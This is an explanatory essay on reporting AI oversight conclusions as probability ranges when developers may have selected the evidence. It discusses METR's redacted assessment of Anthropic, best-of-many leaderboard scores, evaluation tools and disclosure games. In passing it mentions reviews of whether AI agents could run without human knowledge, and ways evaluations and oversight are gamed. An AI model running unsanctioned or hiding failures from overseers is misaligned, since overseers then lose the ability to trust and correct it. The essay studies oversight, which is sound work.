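# Reporting AI oversight conclusions as ranges of probability when the evidence may have been selected

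## The basic ideas of verdicts, probabilities and ranges

When a company builds an AI system, somebody has to judge whether the system is dangerous and tell others the answer. This overseer may be an evaluator, a regulator, a company board or a judge. Overseers seldom gather all the evidence themselves. The developer sends test results, the system under test supplies its own answers, and an AI adviser may argue a case. Any of them can choose what to show, and the overseer often does not know the selection rule, which is the rule used to decide what evidence the overseer would see. Philosophers and statisticians have a theory for states of knowledge like this, called imprecise probability, which allows a conclusion to be a range of probabilities instead of a single one.

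### One passed test

Suppose a developer gives a regulator a genuine record of one passed safety test. The regulator cannot tell whether the developer ran the test once or forty times, or whether it withheld the results of other tests.

The easy case comes first: the developer ran one test and would have reported the result either way. Let the prior probability of danger be 10%, so that one in ten systems of this sort is dangerous. Dangerous systems pass the test 20% of the time and safe ones 95% of the time. Bayes' rule turns these figures into a posterior, the probability of danger once the evidence is in. With only two hypotheses, as Walley (1996), in *Measures of uncertainty in expert systems*, notes, the rule is most convenient in terms of odds:

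posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the system is dangerous, divided by its probability if the system is safe. Here the prior odds are 10 to 90, or 1/9, and the likelihood ratio for a passed test is 0.20/0.95, or about 0.21. Multiplying them gives odds of 0.023, or a probability of 2.3%. Counting systems gives the same result. Of 1,000 such systems, 100 are dangerous, and 20 of those pass. The other 900 are safe, and 855 of those pass. So 20 of the 875 systems that pass are dangerous. A failed test would have raised the probability from 10% to 64%.

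The 20% and 95% in the calculation are the chances that a single run of the test ends in a pass, but the regulator has observed only that the developer showed a pass. A developer who repeated the test until the system passed could show a pass for almost any system. The likelihood ratio would then be close to 1, and the probability of danger would stay at about 10%. If the regulator approves systems whose probability of danger is below 5%, approval depends on whether the developer repeated the test this way, which the regulator cannot see.

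### From one probability to a set

One response is to keep several posteriors instead of looking for the single right one. A credal set is a set of probability distributions that together represent a state of belief. In the example, the distributions share the same prior and test error rates but differ in what they assume about how the developer chose what to send. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares a credal set to a committee whose members each hold one fully definite opinion and update it by Bayes' rule. The posterior range runs from the lowest to the highest posterior on the committee, and its two ends are the lower and upper probability. The range for danger determines the range for safety, so if the upper probability of danger is 30%, the lower probability of safety is 70%.

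Theorists usually take the set to be closed and convex. Convex means that every weighted average of two distributions in the set is also in the set. Convexity doesn't affect the range, because an average of two distributions always yields a posterior between theirs. Different sets can have the same range, so reporting only the range loses information about the set. This loss matters most in cases of dilation, where every possible observation widens the range.

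The idea is about a century old. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix*, John Maynard Keynes argued in his 1921 *Treatise on Probability* that some pairs of probabilities cannot be compared at all, let alone in numbers. From the 1970s onward, Isaac Levi developed a theory of belief based on sets of probability distributions, and Peter Walley's 1991 book did much to make "imprecise probability" the common name.

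The meaning of the two ends is less settled than the arithmetic. Levi (1985), in *Imprecision and Indeterminacy in Probability Judgment*, objects to the natural assumption that every range contains one correct probability that the person giving it has failed to identify. He distinguishes a person who has a definite probability but cannot measure it from a person whose evidence does not justify any single one. He argues that the second person does not lack self-knowledge, and can have reached "a very clear and cool judgment" that a definite number would be arbitrary. Walley also denies that the ends generally enclose a hidden precise probability, though he allows that they sometimes do.

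Selected evidence is closer to those exceptions than most of the philosophers' examples are. The developer chose the evidence in some way, even if not by a rule, and a regulator who learned how could use Bayes' rule to get a single posterior. So it is fairly harmless here to read the range as the set of probabilities the overseer might assign after learning how the evidence was chosen. This reading doesn't settle whether the overseer should choose one number in the meantime, which is where Levi and the orthodox Bayesian disagree.

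### Three kinds of interval

Many readers will mistake a posterior range for a confidence interval or a credible interval. Suppose a developer submits 100 runs of a test, of which 95 are passes, and the regulator wants to know the system's true pass rate. A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that captures the true value in 95% of repeated samples. Here it is about 89% to 98%. A 95% credible interval contains the true value with 95% probability, given a prior and the data. With a flat prior, it is almost the same as the confidence interval here. Both intervals narrow as the sample grows. With 10,000 runs and 9,500 passes, each extends less than half a percentage point either side of 95%.

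Now suppose the developer may have withheld up to as many runs as it submitted. If it withheld 100 runs and all of them failed, the overall pass rate was 95 in 200, or 47.5%. If all of them passed, it was 195 in 200, or 97.5%. With 10,000 submitted runs, the same pass rate among them, and up to 10,000 missing runs, the range is still 47.5% to 97.5%, because the additional data may have been selected in the same way. A complete log would narrow the range, as would good evidence that the developer withheld only a few runs.

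A posterior range for danger can behave in the same way when its width comes from an unknown selection rule, but honest data usually narrows a range whose width comes from an uncertain prior. If a regulator will say only that the prior probability of danger lies between 1% and 99%, one honestly reported pass turns this into a range from 0.2% to 95%, which is not much use. After five honest passes, each independent of the others given whether the system is dangerous, the upper end is below 4%. *Inferences from Multinomial Data*, another of Walley's papers, describes a model for drawing marbles from a bag in which the probabilities start out vacuous, running from 0 to 1, and become more precise as the draws accumulate.

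If the credal set includes one distribution that gives danger a probability of 1 and another that gives it a probability of 0, no test result can change either, and the posterior range stays at 0 to 1. The marble model avoids this problem because it excludes distributions that no data can change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Walley's reply that a model of complete ignorance should not be expected to be useful in practice, and that priors slightly short of complete ignorance still allow learning from evidence. An overseer should therefore find out why a range is wide before paying for more tests.

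### Reasons for using a set

The oldest argument for credal sets rests on a distinction that Keynes drew in *The Weight of Arguments*, a chapter of the *Treatise*. The balance of evidence is how far it favours one side over the other, and its weight is how much relevant evidence there is. A new piece of evidence can lower the probability of a claim, Keynes wrote, "but it will always increase its 'weight'". The standard illustration is a pair of coins. Someone has tossed one of them a hundred times and seen about fifty heads. Nobody knows anything about the other, which may have any bias. Many people would put the probability of heads at one half for both, but using the same number for both leaves out this difference in evidence. A credal set can represent it by giving exactly one half for the tested coin and a wide range for the unknown one. In law, as Peden (2018) points out, "weight of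 evidence" typically means the balance.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a good reason not to use the width of the range as a measure of the weight of evidence, which Walley tentatively suggested doing in his 1991 book. If two equally reliable witnesses testify, one that a coin favours heads and the other that it favours tails, there is more evidence than before, but the range may well be wide because the witnesses conflict. A range can also be narrow on little evidence if the problem happens to have a convenient symmetry. A wide range therefore shows that something is unresolved, but not whether evidence is missing, in conflict or possibly filtered, so an overseer has to add that in words.

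A second argument for ranges is that they can represent suspended judgement. We can treat the lower probability of a claim as the degree to which the evidence supports it. If the range for danger is 5% to 30%, the evidence supports danger to degree 0.05 and safety to degree 0.70. The remaining 0.25, which is the width of the range, measures how much the evidence leaves undecided. With a single probability, this remainder is always zero. Bayesians answer that a single probability can be noncommittal if it spreads belief evenly over the possibilities, but what counts as "evenly" depends on how one describes them. Suppose a regulator knows only that a system's failure rate is between 1 and 100 failures per million requests. Spreading belief evenly over the rate gives a probability of about 51% that it exceeds 50 per million. Spreading belief evenly over the average number of requests between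 failures, which is the inverse of the rate, gives about 1%. The encyclopedia describes an argument of this form by Jake Chandler, and it seems hard to answer without admitting that the choice of description was itself a piece of evidence. A set containing every distribution over the failure rate does not depend on that choice, but it is vacuous.

The third use of sets is to represent the opinions of groups. When the members of a board disagree, Walley suggests taking their lowest and highest probabilities as the ends of a range, whose width then measures the disagreement. Averaging their probabilities instead can produce opinions that nobody holds. For example, two board members might agree that a system's two safeguards fail independently, but one puts each safeguard's chance of failure at 1/3 and the other puts it at 2/3. Averaging their opinions gives each safeguard a 1/2 chance of failing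 and gives both failing together a chance of 5/18, when independence would require 1/4. The average therefore implies a link between the safeguards that both members reject. Levi requires sets to be convex, which means they must include such averages. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes this awkwardness, though the averages never change the ends of the range for any one claim.

### The case for one number

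Bayesians who keep to single probabilities reply that they can convey weight by also stating how far new evidence would shift the number. Two people can give the same number and differ greatly in how well it would hold up against new evidence, a property that the philosopher Brian Skyrms calls resiliency. In the example of the passed test, one regulator thinks, having seen the pass, that the developer is as likely as not to have reported honestly, and that otherwise it would have produced a pass for any system. Averaging 2.3% (if the report was honest) and 10% (if it wasn't) gives this regulator a probability of danger of about 6%. A colleague assessing another system also says 6%, based on a long record of similar systems with complete logs. Learning how the developer chose its evidence would move the regulator to 2.3% or 10%, while a comparable discovery would barely move the colleague.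 Each can say so in a sentence, and a reader who gets "6%, but the log would move this to 2.3% or 10%" has all the information a range would have supplied.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that resiliency makes no difference to choice. Someone who maximises expected value will treat a shaky 6% and a solid 6% alike when placing a bet, whereas many people prefer to bet on known odds. In Daniel Ellsberg's example, an urn holds thirty red balls and sixty that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single probability fits both preferences. The encyclopedia also reports Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein's explanation that people may behave this way because they suspect that whoever offers the bet has rigged the odds. The same suspicion would often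 be reasonable for an overseer dealing with a developer, and an ordinary model with precise probabilities can include it.

Advocates of ranges complain that precise probabilities are arbitrary, but Carr (2019), in *Imprecise evidence without imprecise credences*, applies the same complaint to ranges. The complaint is easiest to make about extreme precision, as when Clifton, in *You probably already like imprecise probabilities*, asks how anyone could have a probability to eight digits. Carr argues that if the evidence is too murky to favour 0.44 over 0.45, it is also too murky to favour a range of 0.2 to 0.8 over one of 0.2 to 0.80001. She proposes instead keeping a precise probability and being openly uncertain about whether it is the one the evidence supports.

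The objection looks right for ranges that have no particular basis. It has less force when the ends of the range follow from an assumption that the overseer can write down, such as "the developer ran this test at most ten times". The assumption may still be arbitrary, but a reader can see it and dispute it. The 6% above also depends on an assumption, the even odds on honest reporting. A range that ignores those odds discards information if they come from past audits of the developer, but if the regulator made them up, the single number looks more certain than it is.

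### Four forms of report

An overseer's report can differ from what the overseer believes, and it can take four main forms. A point verdict states a category, such as "safe" or "below the threshold", without a probability. It is the easiest form to act on, but it depends on the overseer's threshold. A city that wants the probability of danger below 1% cannot rely on a verdict of "safe" from a regulator whose threshold is 5%. If the regulator reports a single probability, such as 2.3%, the city can apply its own threshold, but it cannot see how much of the figure depends on honest reporting.

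A range shows that dependence. It can also extend across the line, leaving the city to decide what to do. The remaining form is a one-sided upper bound, such as "the probability of danger is at most 10%". This keeps the upper end, which matters to a cautious reader, and drops the lower end, which a developer's choice of evidence is most likely to have made too low. But systems with ranges of 0.1% to 10% and 9% to 10% then get the same report.

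## How AI safety assessments report uncertainty and selected evidence

Published assessments of AI developers usually combine several of these forms. One of the most detailed is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most capable AI models. METR set out to estimate how much faster Anthropic, the developer of Claude, was improving its models than before, and how much of the change came from AI doing part of the research. If AI systems speed up work on their successors, overseers have less time to check each one. METR published a central estimate with several ranges around it, and said that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative.

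### What METR saw

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team equivalent to roughly 2.5 full-time employees spent 12 August to 29 October 2026 at Anthropic. The team held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and staff use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of AI models, mostly for analysing the data.

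The data included scores for models that Anthropic had not released. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that METR also learned when each model became available to most employees, which can happen long before a launch or without one. Launched models are therefore a selected sample of what a developer has built, and here the selection made progress look slower. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that adding recent internal models raised one estimate of the acceleration from about 1.7 times to about 1.9 times. Mowshowitz writes that with public models alone, one could still argue that a single model had jumped ahead and that the rate of progress had not changed.

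Anthropic kept some control over what METR saw. It could decline individual requests. Halfway through, it dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion about that split. METR neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models itself.

### Three ranges around one estimate

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was likely improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This conclusion applies to well-specified tasks, where someone can state the goal clearly and grade the result. For the statistical part of the evidence, METR compared how fast scores rose before and after October 2025 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one scale.

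| Estimate | Multiple of the earlier rate | What the range covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2; METR would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 | METR's informal weighing of everything it saw |
| Main analysis of the index | 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 | uncertainty in each model's score |
| Alternative analyses of the index | 1.1 to 2.9 | different assumptions in the analysis |

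The confidence interval is calculated with the method held fixed, so, as Brinsa notes, it doesn't account for the choice of which models to include. When METR included models from all developers, its estimate was 1.4 times, below the interval's lower bound. Bot Mutiny reports that METR said this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

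The range from 1.1 to 2.9 is closer to a posterior range. A composite index needs an assumption about how the difficulty of its tasks is distributed, because a gain of ten points on an easy benchmark may represent less progress than the same gain on a hard one. METR tried several assumptions and found that most fitted the data about equally well. So we can't tell from the data whether the rate of progress barely rose or almost tripled, and METR reported how much the answer depends on the assumption. Each analysis also has sampling error, so a range that included both sources of uncertainty would be wider.

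METR's overall judgement used evidence beyond the index. METR stated no probability for the values 1.3 and 3, so nobody could later check whether it was well calibrated. Other writers soon dropped some of these distinctions. Mowshowitz labelled the range a "CI", the usual abbreviation for confidence interval. The one-line summary of AP's (2026) story gave only the central figure, "around twice as quickly", and left out the restriction to well-specified tasks.

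The share of the acceleration that comes from AI is even less certain. METR guessed that it was about 80%. If the rate of progress doubled and the contributions add together, the rate without AI would be 1.2 times the old one. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought that factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about the share. In informal polls, their average estimate was that the best internal model made them about twelve times faster at their own work, which METR treated as very loose evidence. Researchers who can set up experiments quickly may still have to wait for training runs.

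### What the redactions do to a reader

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the assessment, and METR could not overrule it. Anthropic said it was withholding confidential details that could speed up its competitors. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing items include key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

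No interval in the table measures the effect of redaction on an outside reader. METR had seen the redacted evidence when it judged that 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising, so the redactions did not affect its own estimate. An outside reader can adopt that range on trust, but checking it means starting from the public evidence, where the index alone allows anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and guessing what the missing material contained. METR conceded that this leaves the public relying on its judgement "much more than would be ideal."

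The stated reason for the redactions weakly suggests that the missing evidence would tend to support a higher estimate. If Anthropic removed whatever would help competitors go faster, it probably removed descriptions of methods that work. Mowshowitz likewise reads the assessment as the part of a stronger case that METR had permission to publish. But METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations", and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's remained uncertain. Full disclosure would therefore not necessarily produce a narrow range near the top.

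Some conclusions are published without the analysis behind them. According to Mowshowitz, one of METR's central findings is that it observed no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further. He adds that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so readers can't tell how hard METR looked or how close any bottleneck came to mattering.

The statistical ranges do not account for evidence that METR requested and Anthropic declined to provide. METR could allow for this missing evidence only informally, in its overall judgement. Readers also have to trust METR's independence. METR disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed the member's work. It also noted that it could lose future access to companies if it criticised redactions.

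### An estimate just below a threshold

On the same day, METR published a review of the risk report Anthropic had released three months earlier, in August 2026. Anthropic had written in the report that AI was speeding up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2." This mattered because Anthropic's safety policy used a doubling as a threshold. *AI hallucinating misleading information*, a LessWrong post, quotes the definition as "a doubling over pre-AI-assisted rates of progress."

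METR had read the private version. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97 times. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

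The public wording was not false, because if an estimate just below 2 is more likely too high than too low, the probability that the true figure exceeds 2 is less than one half. But that wording fits a probability of 1% as well as one of 45%. Either "1.97" or "plausibly above 2" would have shown readers that the question was open.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold. The October estimate of "about twice" does not settle which of them was right about August, because it describes a later date and compares progress with a period that may already have included some help from AI. Anthropic's threshold refers to progress before such help.

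Categories can also stay the same while confidence falls. Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic had become less confident in its August assessment because its most concrete tests were saturating, meaning they no longer registered improvements in the models. A blog commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the rating for automated research still stayed at "low". A probability range would have shown the drop in confidence by widening.

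In February 2026 Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from its model Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker one, automating research was "very low". METR agreed, partly because of later evidence that included its own tests of the model, but it found the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate. It wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had relied on that evidence alone. METR criticised a staff survey for its small sample and coarse answer options, and because Anthropic had counted one missing response as a negative. If nine out of ten people give negative answers and one gives no answer, the share of positive answers is between 0% and 10%. Counting the missing answer as a negative, as Anthropic did, would give a result of 0%.

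### Redaction statements

METR's reviews come with a redaction statement, a short note on who could remove material and whether the conclusions depend on anything missing. Readers can use this statement to discard some of the selection rules they would otherwise have to consider, though how many they can discard depends on its wording.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic had the right to veto their review or redact any part of it, but made no redactions, and that none of their conclusions changed during Anthropic's publication review. Readers can therefore rule out cuts to the text, but not selection at an earlier stage, because the reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report.

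METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which concerns the February report, is a similar case. METR found no specific redactions that Anthropic wanted it to comment on, but the report relied heavily on non-public evidence, and METR did not examine whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out. A document may need no redactions because its writers left out the sensitive material from the start. Reviewers are better placed when they can compare versions. Anthropic made this possible for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) by sharing both redacted and unredacted drafts.

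METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without human knowledge or permission. METR made the weaker statement that, apart from the redactions it noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. It said it had noted only the redactions it judged highly relevant, and that the companies had removed other supporting details without any note. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant, and acknowledged that its need for good relationships with the companies had affected such decisions.

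The four companies could not veto the final report, but each could have left the exercise silently before approving the release of its information. In the example of the passed test, suppose that a developer takes the test once and withdraws silently if its system fails. A published pass still implies a 2.3% probability of danger, because every pass is still published. But a failure goes unreported. Readers who cannot distinguish the developer that withdrew from the many that never took part will stay near the prior of 10%, although they would put the probability of danger at 64% if they knew why it withdrew. A redaction statement in a published report cannot help them, because a developer that withdraws has no report.

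### Measured selection on a public leaderboard

Redaction statements describe selection in words, while *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 paper by Shivalika Singh and colleagues, measured it on Chatbot Arena. On this website, people compare answers from two unnamed AI models and vote for the better one. The site used the votes to score and rank the models. Singh and colleagues found that a few companies could test several variants of a model privately and choose which scores to make public. Meta tested 27 private variants before it released its Llama 4 models.

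Publishing the best of many scores inflates the result even if the variants are equally good. Suppose 27 equally good variants each receive a score with an independent, normally distributed error of the same typical size. The best score will on average be about two standard deviations too high. An ordinary 95% confidence interval around that score will contain the true value only about half the time, because the chance that all 27 errors stay below 1.96 standard deviations is 0.975^27, or about 0.50. More votes per variant would shrink the errors, but the interval would shrink in proportion and miss the true value just as often.

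The calculation gives the size of the problem only for the simplest case, in which the variants are identical. Meta's variants presumably differed, so the best one may really have been better. The leaderboard's operators also disputed parts of the analysis. But readers who know the number of variants can correct for much of the inflation, which they would have no reason to suspect from the published score and its interval alone.

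Singh and colleagues also measured unequal access to the votes and questions the site collected. They estimated that Google received 19.2% of the data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received 29.7%. In their experiments, training on such data produced relative gains of up to 112% on questions like those on the site. This problem differs from choosing the best score because it makes the test less representative of other uses, and counting the private variants would not reveal it.

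### Formal methods for evaluations and safety arguments

Statistical tools for AI evaluation concentrate on sources of uncertainty other than the selection of evidence. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published one such tool, HiBayES, in 2025. It uses hierarchical Bayesian models, which account for the grouping of repeated runs by question and of questions by topic. A hundred runs of ten questions usually contain less information than single runs of a hundred questions, and an analysis that treats all the runs as independent will give intervals that are too narrow. HiBayES also uses results in one topic to inform the estimate for another, which helps when an evaluation has fewer than twenty data points. It models sampling error well. A user can change the prior and repeat the analysis, but each analysis starts from one prior and takes the submitted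 results as given.

HIP-LLM, a method that Robab Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues proposed in 2025, uses imprecise probability directly. They define a model's reliability as the probability that it will complete a certain number of future tasks without failure, given how often each kind of task comes up in use. Their method is also hierarchical, but it starts from a set of priors and reports the lowest and highest results, so it covers both sampling error and uncertainty about the prior. Because it weights tasks by how often they come up in use, it can also correct for a test with too many questions of one kind, if the overseer knows the right weights.

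If a developer deletes failed runs before handing over its data, HIP-LLM will treat the remaining runs as unselected evidence, and adding more of them will narrow its range around the wrong value. Neither method includes a selection ratio, the factor by which the choice of evidence multiplies the odds of danger. An overseer could add one, but would have to estimate it from what they know about the developer, because the submitted results look the same whether or not runs were deleted.

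Safety cases have more room for such doubts. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe, in which evidence supports smaller claims and those support the main one. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), Stephen Barrett and colleagues examined how to attach a level of confidence to the main claim. They worked through a case about the misuse of AI for cyberattacks and found that confidence was hard to quantify, but that trying to quantify it could improve the argument. For the claims at the bottom of the argument, they had language models play a panel of experts who give probabilities and revise them. These probabilities are judgements, so they can reflect sampling error, doubts about the prior or suspicion of the developer, but the method doesn't guarantee that they reflect any of these. If assessors think of selection, they can record it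 as what safety engineers call a defeater, a specific reason why a claim might fail, such as "The developer may have withheld failed tests."

Combining many such judgements into one number can introduce new errors. In 2017, NASA researchers Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway reviewed proposed methods for calculating confidence in safety arguments. Advocates usually supported a method with an example in which it gave a plausible answer, but Graydon and Holloway constructed other cases in which the methods gave implausible ones. They concluded that the methods needed more validation before anyone used them to decide whether to put a critical system into service.

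Multiplying or averaging the probabilities of a safety argument's premises can give a misleading result. Suppose the argument depends on twenty premises, all of which must be true. If an assessor gives each premise a probability of 95% and multiplies them as though they were independent, the result is 36%, which may be far too low if the premises tend to be true or false together. Averaging can give a result that is far too high. If nineteen premises have a probability of 99% and one has a probability of zero, the average is 94%, although the argument has failed. A developer who chose which premises to include could raise the average further by adding premises that are almost certain to be true.

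## Reaching one probability by modelling whoever chose the evidence

A Bayesian regulator in the example would use Bayes' rule to update on the fact that the developer showed it a pass. It would need to know how likely the developer would be to show a pass if the system were dangerous, and how likely if it were safe. Both probabilities depend on the selection rule. An overseer who knows the rule, or can assign a probability to each possible rule, gets a single posterior even from very one-sided evidence.

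### Protocols

The statistician Glenn Shafer argued in 1985 that Bayes' rule needs a protocol, a set of rules fixing what a person might learn at each point. Shafer (2021) returns to the argument in *On the History and Limitations of Probability Updating* and represents a protocol as a branching tree of observations. Three pass-or-fail tests have eight possible sequences of results and 256 events, where an event is any set of sequences. Someone who watches the tests in order is always at one of 15 positions on the tree, from "no results yet" to a complete sequence. "The system passed at least one test" is one of the 256 events but matches none of the 15 positions. A regulator who hears it from the developer needs a different protocol that covers what the developer would have said after each sequence.

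In *Response to the Discussion of Belief Functions*, Shafer uses an old puzzle to show what goes wrong without a model of whoever chose the evidence. Art knows that his prison will execute one of three inmates (Art, Bob or Carl) and gives each a probability of 1/3. A guard who knows which one isn't allowed to tell Art his fate, but agrees to name one of the others who will go free, and names Carl. If Art conditions on "Carl will go free", his probability of dying rises to 1/2. The same would have happened if the guard had named Bob, so Art would grow more worried whatever he heard, which makes no sense.

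Art can resolve the puzzle by conditioning on what the guard said. If Bob is to die, the guard has to name Carl. If Art is to die, the guard can name either Bob or Carl. Suppose he tosses a coin to decide. He is then twice as likely to name Carl if Bob is to die as if Art is, so Art's probability of dying stays at 1/3. But Shafer says that if Art has no idea how the guard chooses, he cannot make a good Bayesian argument. Shafer also warns that people who condition on whatever they hear may be open to manipulation by those who supply the information.

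The usual Bayesian reply is that one should condition on everything one has learned, including the fact of having learned it. Shafer accepts this but thinks it exposes the problem, because it requires a probability model of the whole process of learning. Once someone states that demand openly, "it becomes obvious that the demand often cannot be satisfied."

### When the overseer can ignore selection

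Selection is harmless when the chance of receiving a particular report is the same in every situation in which the report would be true. Statisticians call this condition coarsening at random, and Grünwald and Halpern study it in *Updating Probabilities*. When it holds, the overseer can condition on the report's content and ignore how the report was selected.

Suppose a system has taken two tests, each with the error rates of the running example, and the results are independent given whether the system is dangerous. The regulator hears only "It passed test 1." If an inspector picked one of the two tests at random and reported its result, the regulator would hear this half the time whenever the system had passed test 1, whatever happened on test 2. Coarsening at random therefore holds, and the probability of danger is 2.3%. If the report instead comes from a developer who mentions every pass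 and no failures, the regulator can infer that the system failed test 2. The probability of danger given one pass and one failure is 27%.

Sometimes no selection rule can satisfy coarsening at random. *Robust Probability Updating* (2015) gives an example in which someone sees a die roll and says either "it is between 1 and 4" or "it is between 3 and 6". After a 1, only the first statement is true, so the speaker must make it. Coarsening at random would then require the speaker to make it after every 3 as well. The same argument from a roll of 6 requires the second statement after every 3, and the speaker can't make both. If the speaker tosses a coin to choose after a 3 or a 4, the probability of a 3 given the first statement is 1/6, rather than the 1/4 someone would get from the statement's content alone.

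Grünwald and Halpern conclude that the condition holds rather infrequently. An overseer who ignores selection is therefore making a strong assumption, in effect treating the developer like the inspector who draws lots. This seems to me the best reason for trying to model selection.

### The passed test under different selection rules

If the developer ran the test five times and reported the best result, a dangerous system had five chances to pass. Assuming independent runs, it fails all five with probability 0.8^5, or about 33%, so the developer can show a pass 67% of the time. A safe system almost always passes at least once, so the likelihood ratio is 0.67 and the probability of danger is 7.0%. The last column of the table gives the selection ratio, which compares the odds of danger with those under honest reporting.

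| Selection rule | Chance of showing a pass if dangerous | Chance if safe | Probability of danger after a pass | Selection ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One run, reported either way | 20% | 95% | 2.3% | 1 |
| Best of two runs | 36% | 99.8% | 3.9% | 1.7 |
| Best of five runs | 67% | nearly 100% | 7.0% | 3.2 |
| Unlimited retries for everyone | 100% | 100% | 10% | 4.75 |
| Unlimited retries if dangerous, one run if safe | 100% | 95% | 10.5% | 5 |
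| Even chance of the first rule or the one above | 60% | 95% | 6.6% | 3 |

If every developer retries without limit, the probability returns to the prior of 10%. It rises slightly above 10% if only the developers of dangerous systems retry, because a few safe systems then fail their single run.

In the last row, the regulator doesn't know which rule applies. It thinks there is an even chance that developers of dangerous systems retry until they pass, while developers of safe ones run the test once. The regulator first averages the chances that a dangerous system passes, 20% and 100%, to get 60%. Bayes' rule then gives a 6.6% probability that a system that passed is dangerous. Averaging the final probabilities, 2.3% and 10.5%, would give 6.4%. This is slightly too low because a pass is slight evidence that the developer retried.

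The even chance of retrying is invented, and the probability of danger depends on it. A 10% chance of retrying gives a 3.2% probability of danger, and a 90% chance gives 9.7%. But a regulator with a threshold of 5% only has to decide whether the chance of retrying is above or below about 31%, where the probability of danger crosses the threshold. Audits of earlier submissions might well show which it is.

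Without audits, the regulator can try to work out the probability of danger from the developer's incentives. Suppose each retry costs a little, and safe developers still run the test once. If the regulator accepts every pass, every dangerous developer retries, the probability of danger after a pass is 10.5%, and the regulator should stop accepting passes. If it accepts none, no developer retries, the probability is 2.3%, and the regulator should start accepting passes again. The only equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its behaviour alone, is for dangerous developers to retry 31% of the time and the regulator to accept some passes but not all. The probability of danger after a pass is then exactly 5%, which is the regulator's threshold, so the test no longer helps it decide.

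### Why silence can count as bad news

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom published the central argument about what happens when developers can withhold evidence but not forge it. For example, a test might grade systems from A to E, with all five grades equally common. The probability of danger is 1% for grade A, 3% for B, 6% for C, 12% for D and 28% for E, an average of 10%. The regulator knows that every developer has a grade, and every developer wants its system to look as safe as possible.

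If every developer stayed silent, the regulator would give each system a probability of 10%. Developers with an A, B or C would do better by showing their grades. Once they do, only developers with a D or an E are silent, and the regulator raises its estimate for silent systems to 20%. Now a developer with a D gains by showing it, since 12% is better than 20%. That leaves only the Es silent, and the regulator puts them at 28%. Economists call this process unravelling, and it ends with the regulator knowing every grade.

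Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves the result for a salesman with private data about a product. The salesman can always show everything, so in equilibrium his report never leaves the buyer's estimate of quality lower than full disclosure would. The estimate is never higher either, because a buyer who reasons correctly can't overestimate on average, so a higher estimate in some cases would require a lower one in others. The salesman therefore conceals nothing that matters to the buyer. Milgrom says that Grossman's argument is essentially the same.

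This outcome is very good for the overseer, because interpreting silence sceptically has the same effect as a law requiring disclosure. Milgrom points out that it depends on the buyer being able to check even the statement "I have reported everything I know". A regulator with one record of one passed test is far from being able to check that.

### Competing parties

An overseer could also rely on rival parties to reveal evidence that others leave out. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, asked whether competition between parties with verifiable evidence brings out everything relevant. A sophisticated decision-maker who knows what evidence exists and what the parties want may not need competition, since scepticism towards a single party is enough. If the decision-maker is unsophisticated or poorly informed, competition is not generally sufficient,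 but it can make up for those weaknesses when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. According to Gentzkow and Kamenica, full revelation in such games requires that, whatever the truth is, at least one party wants it known.

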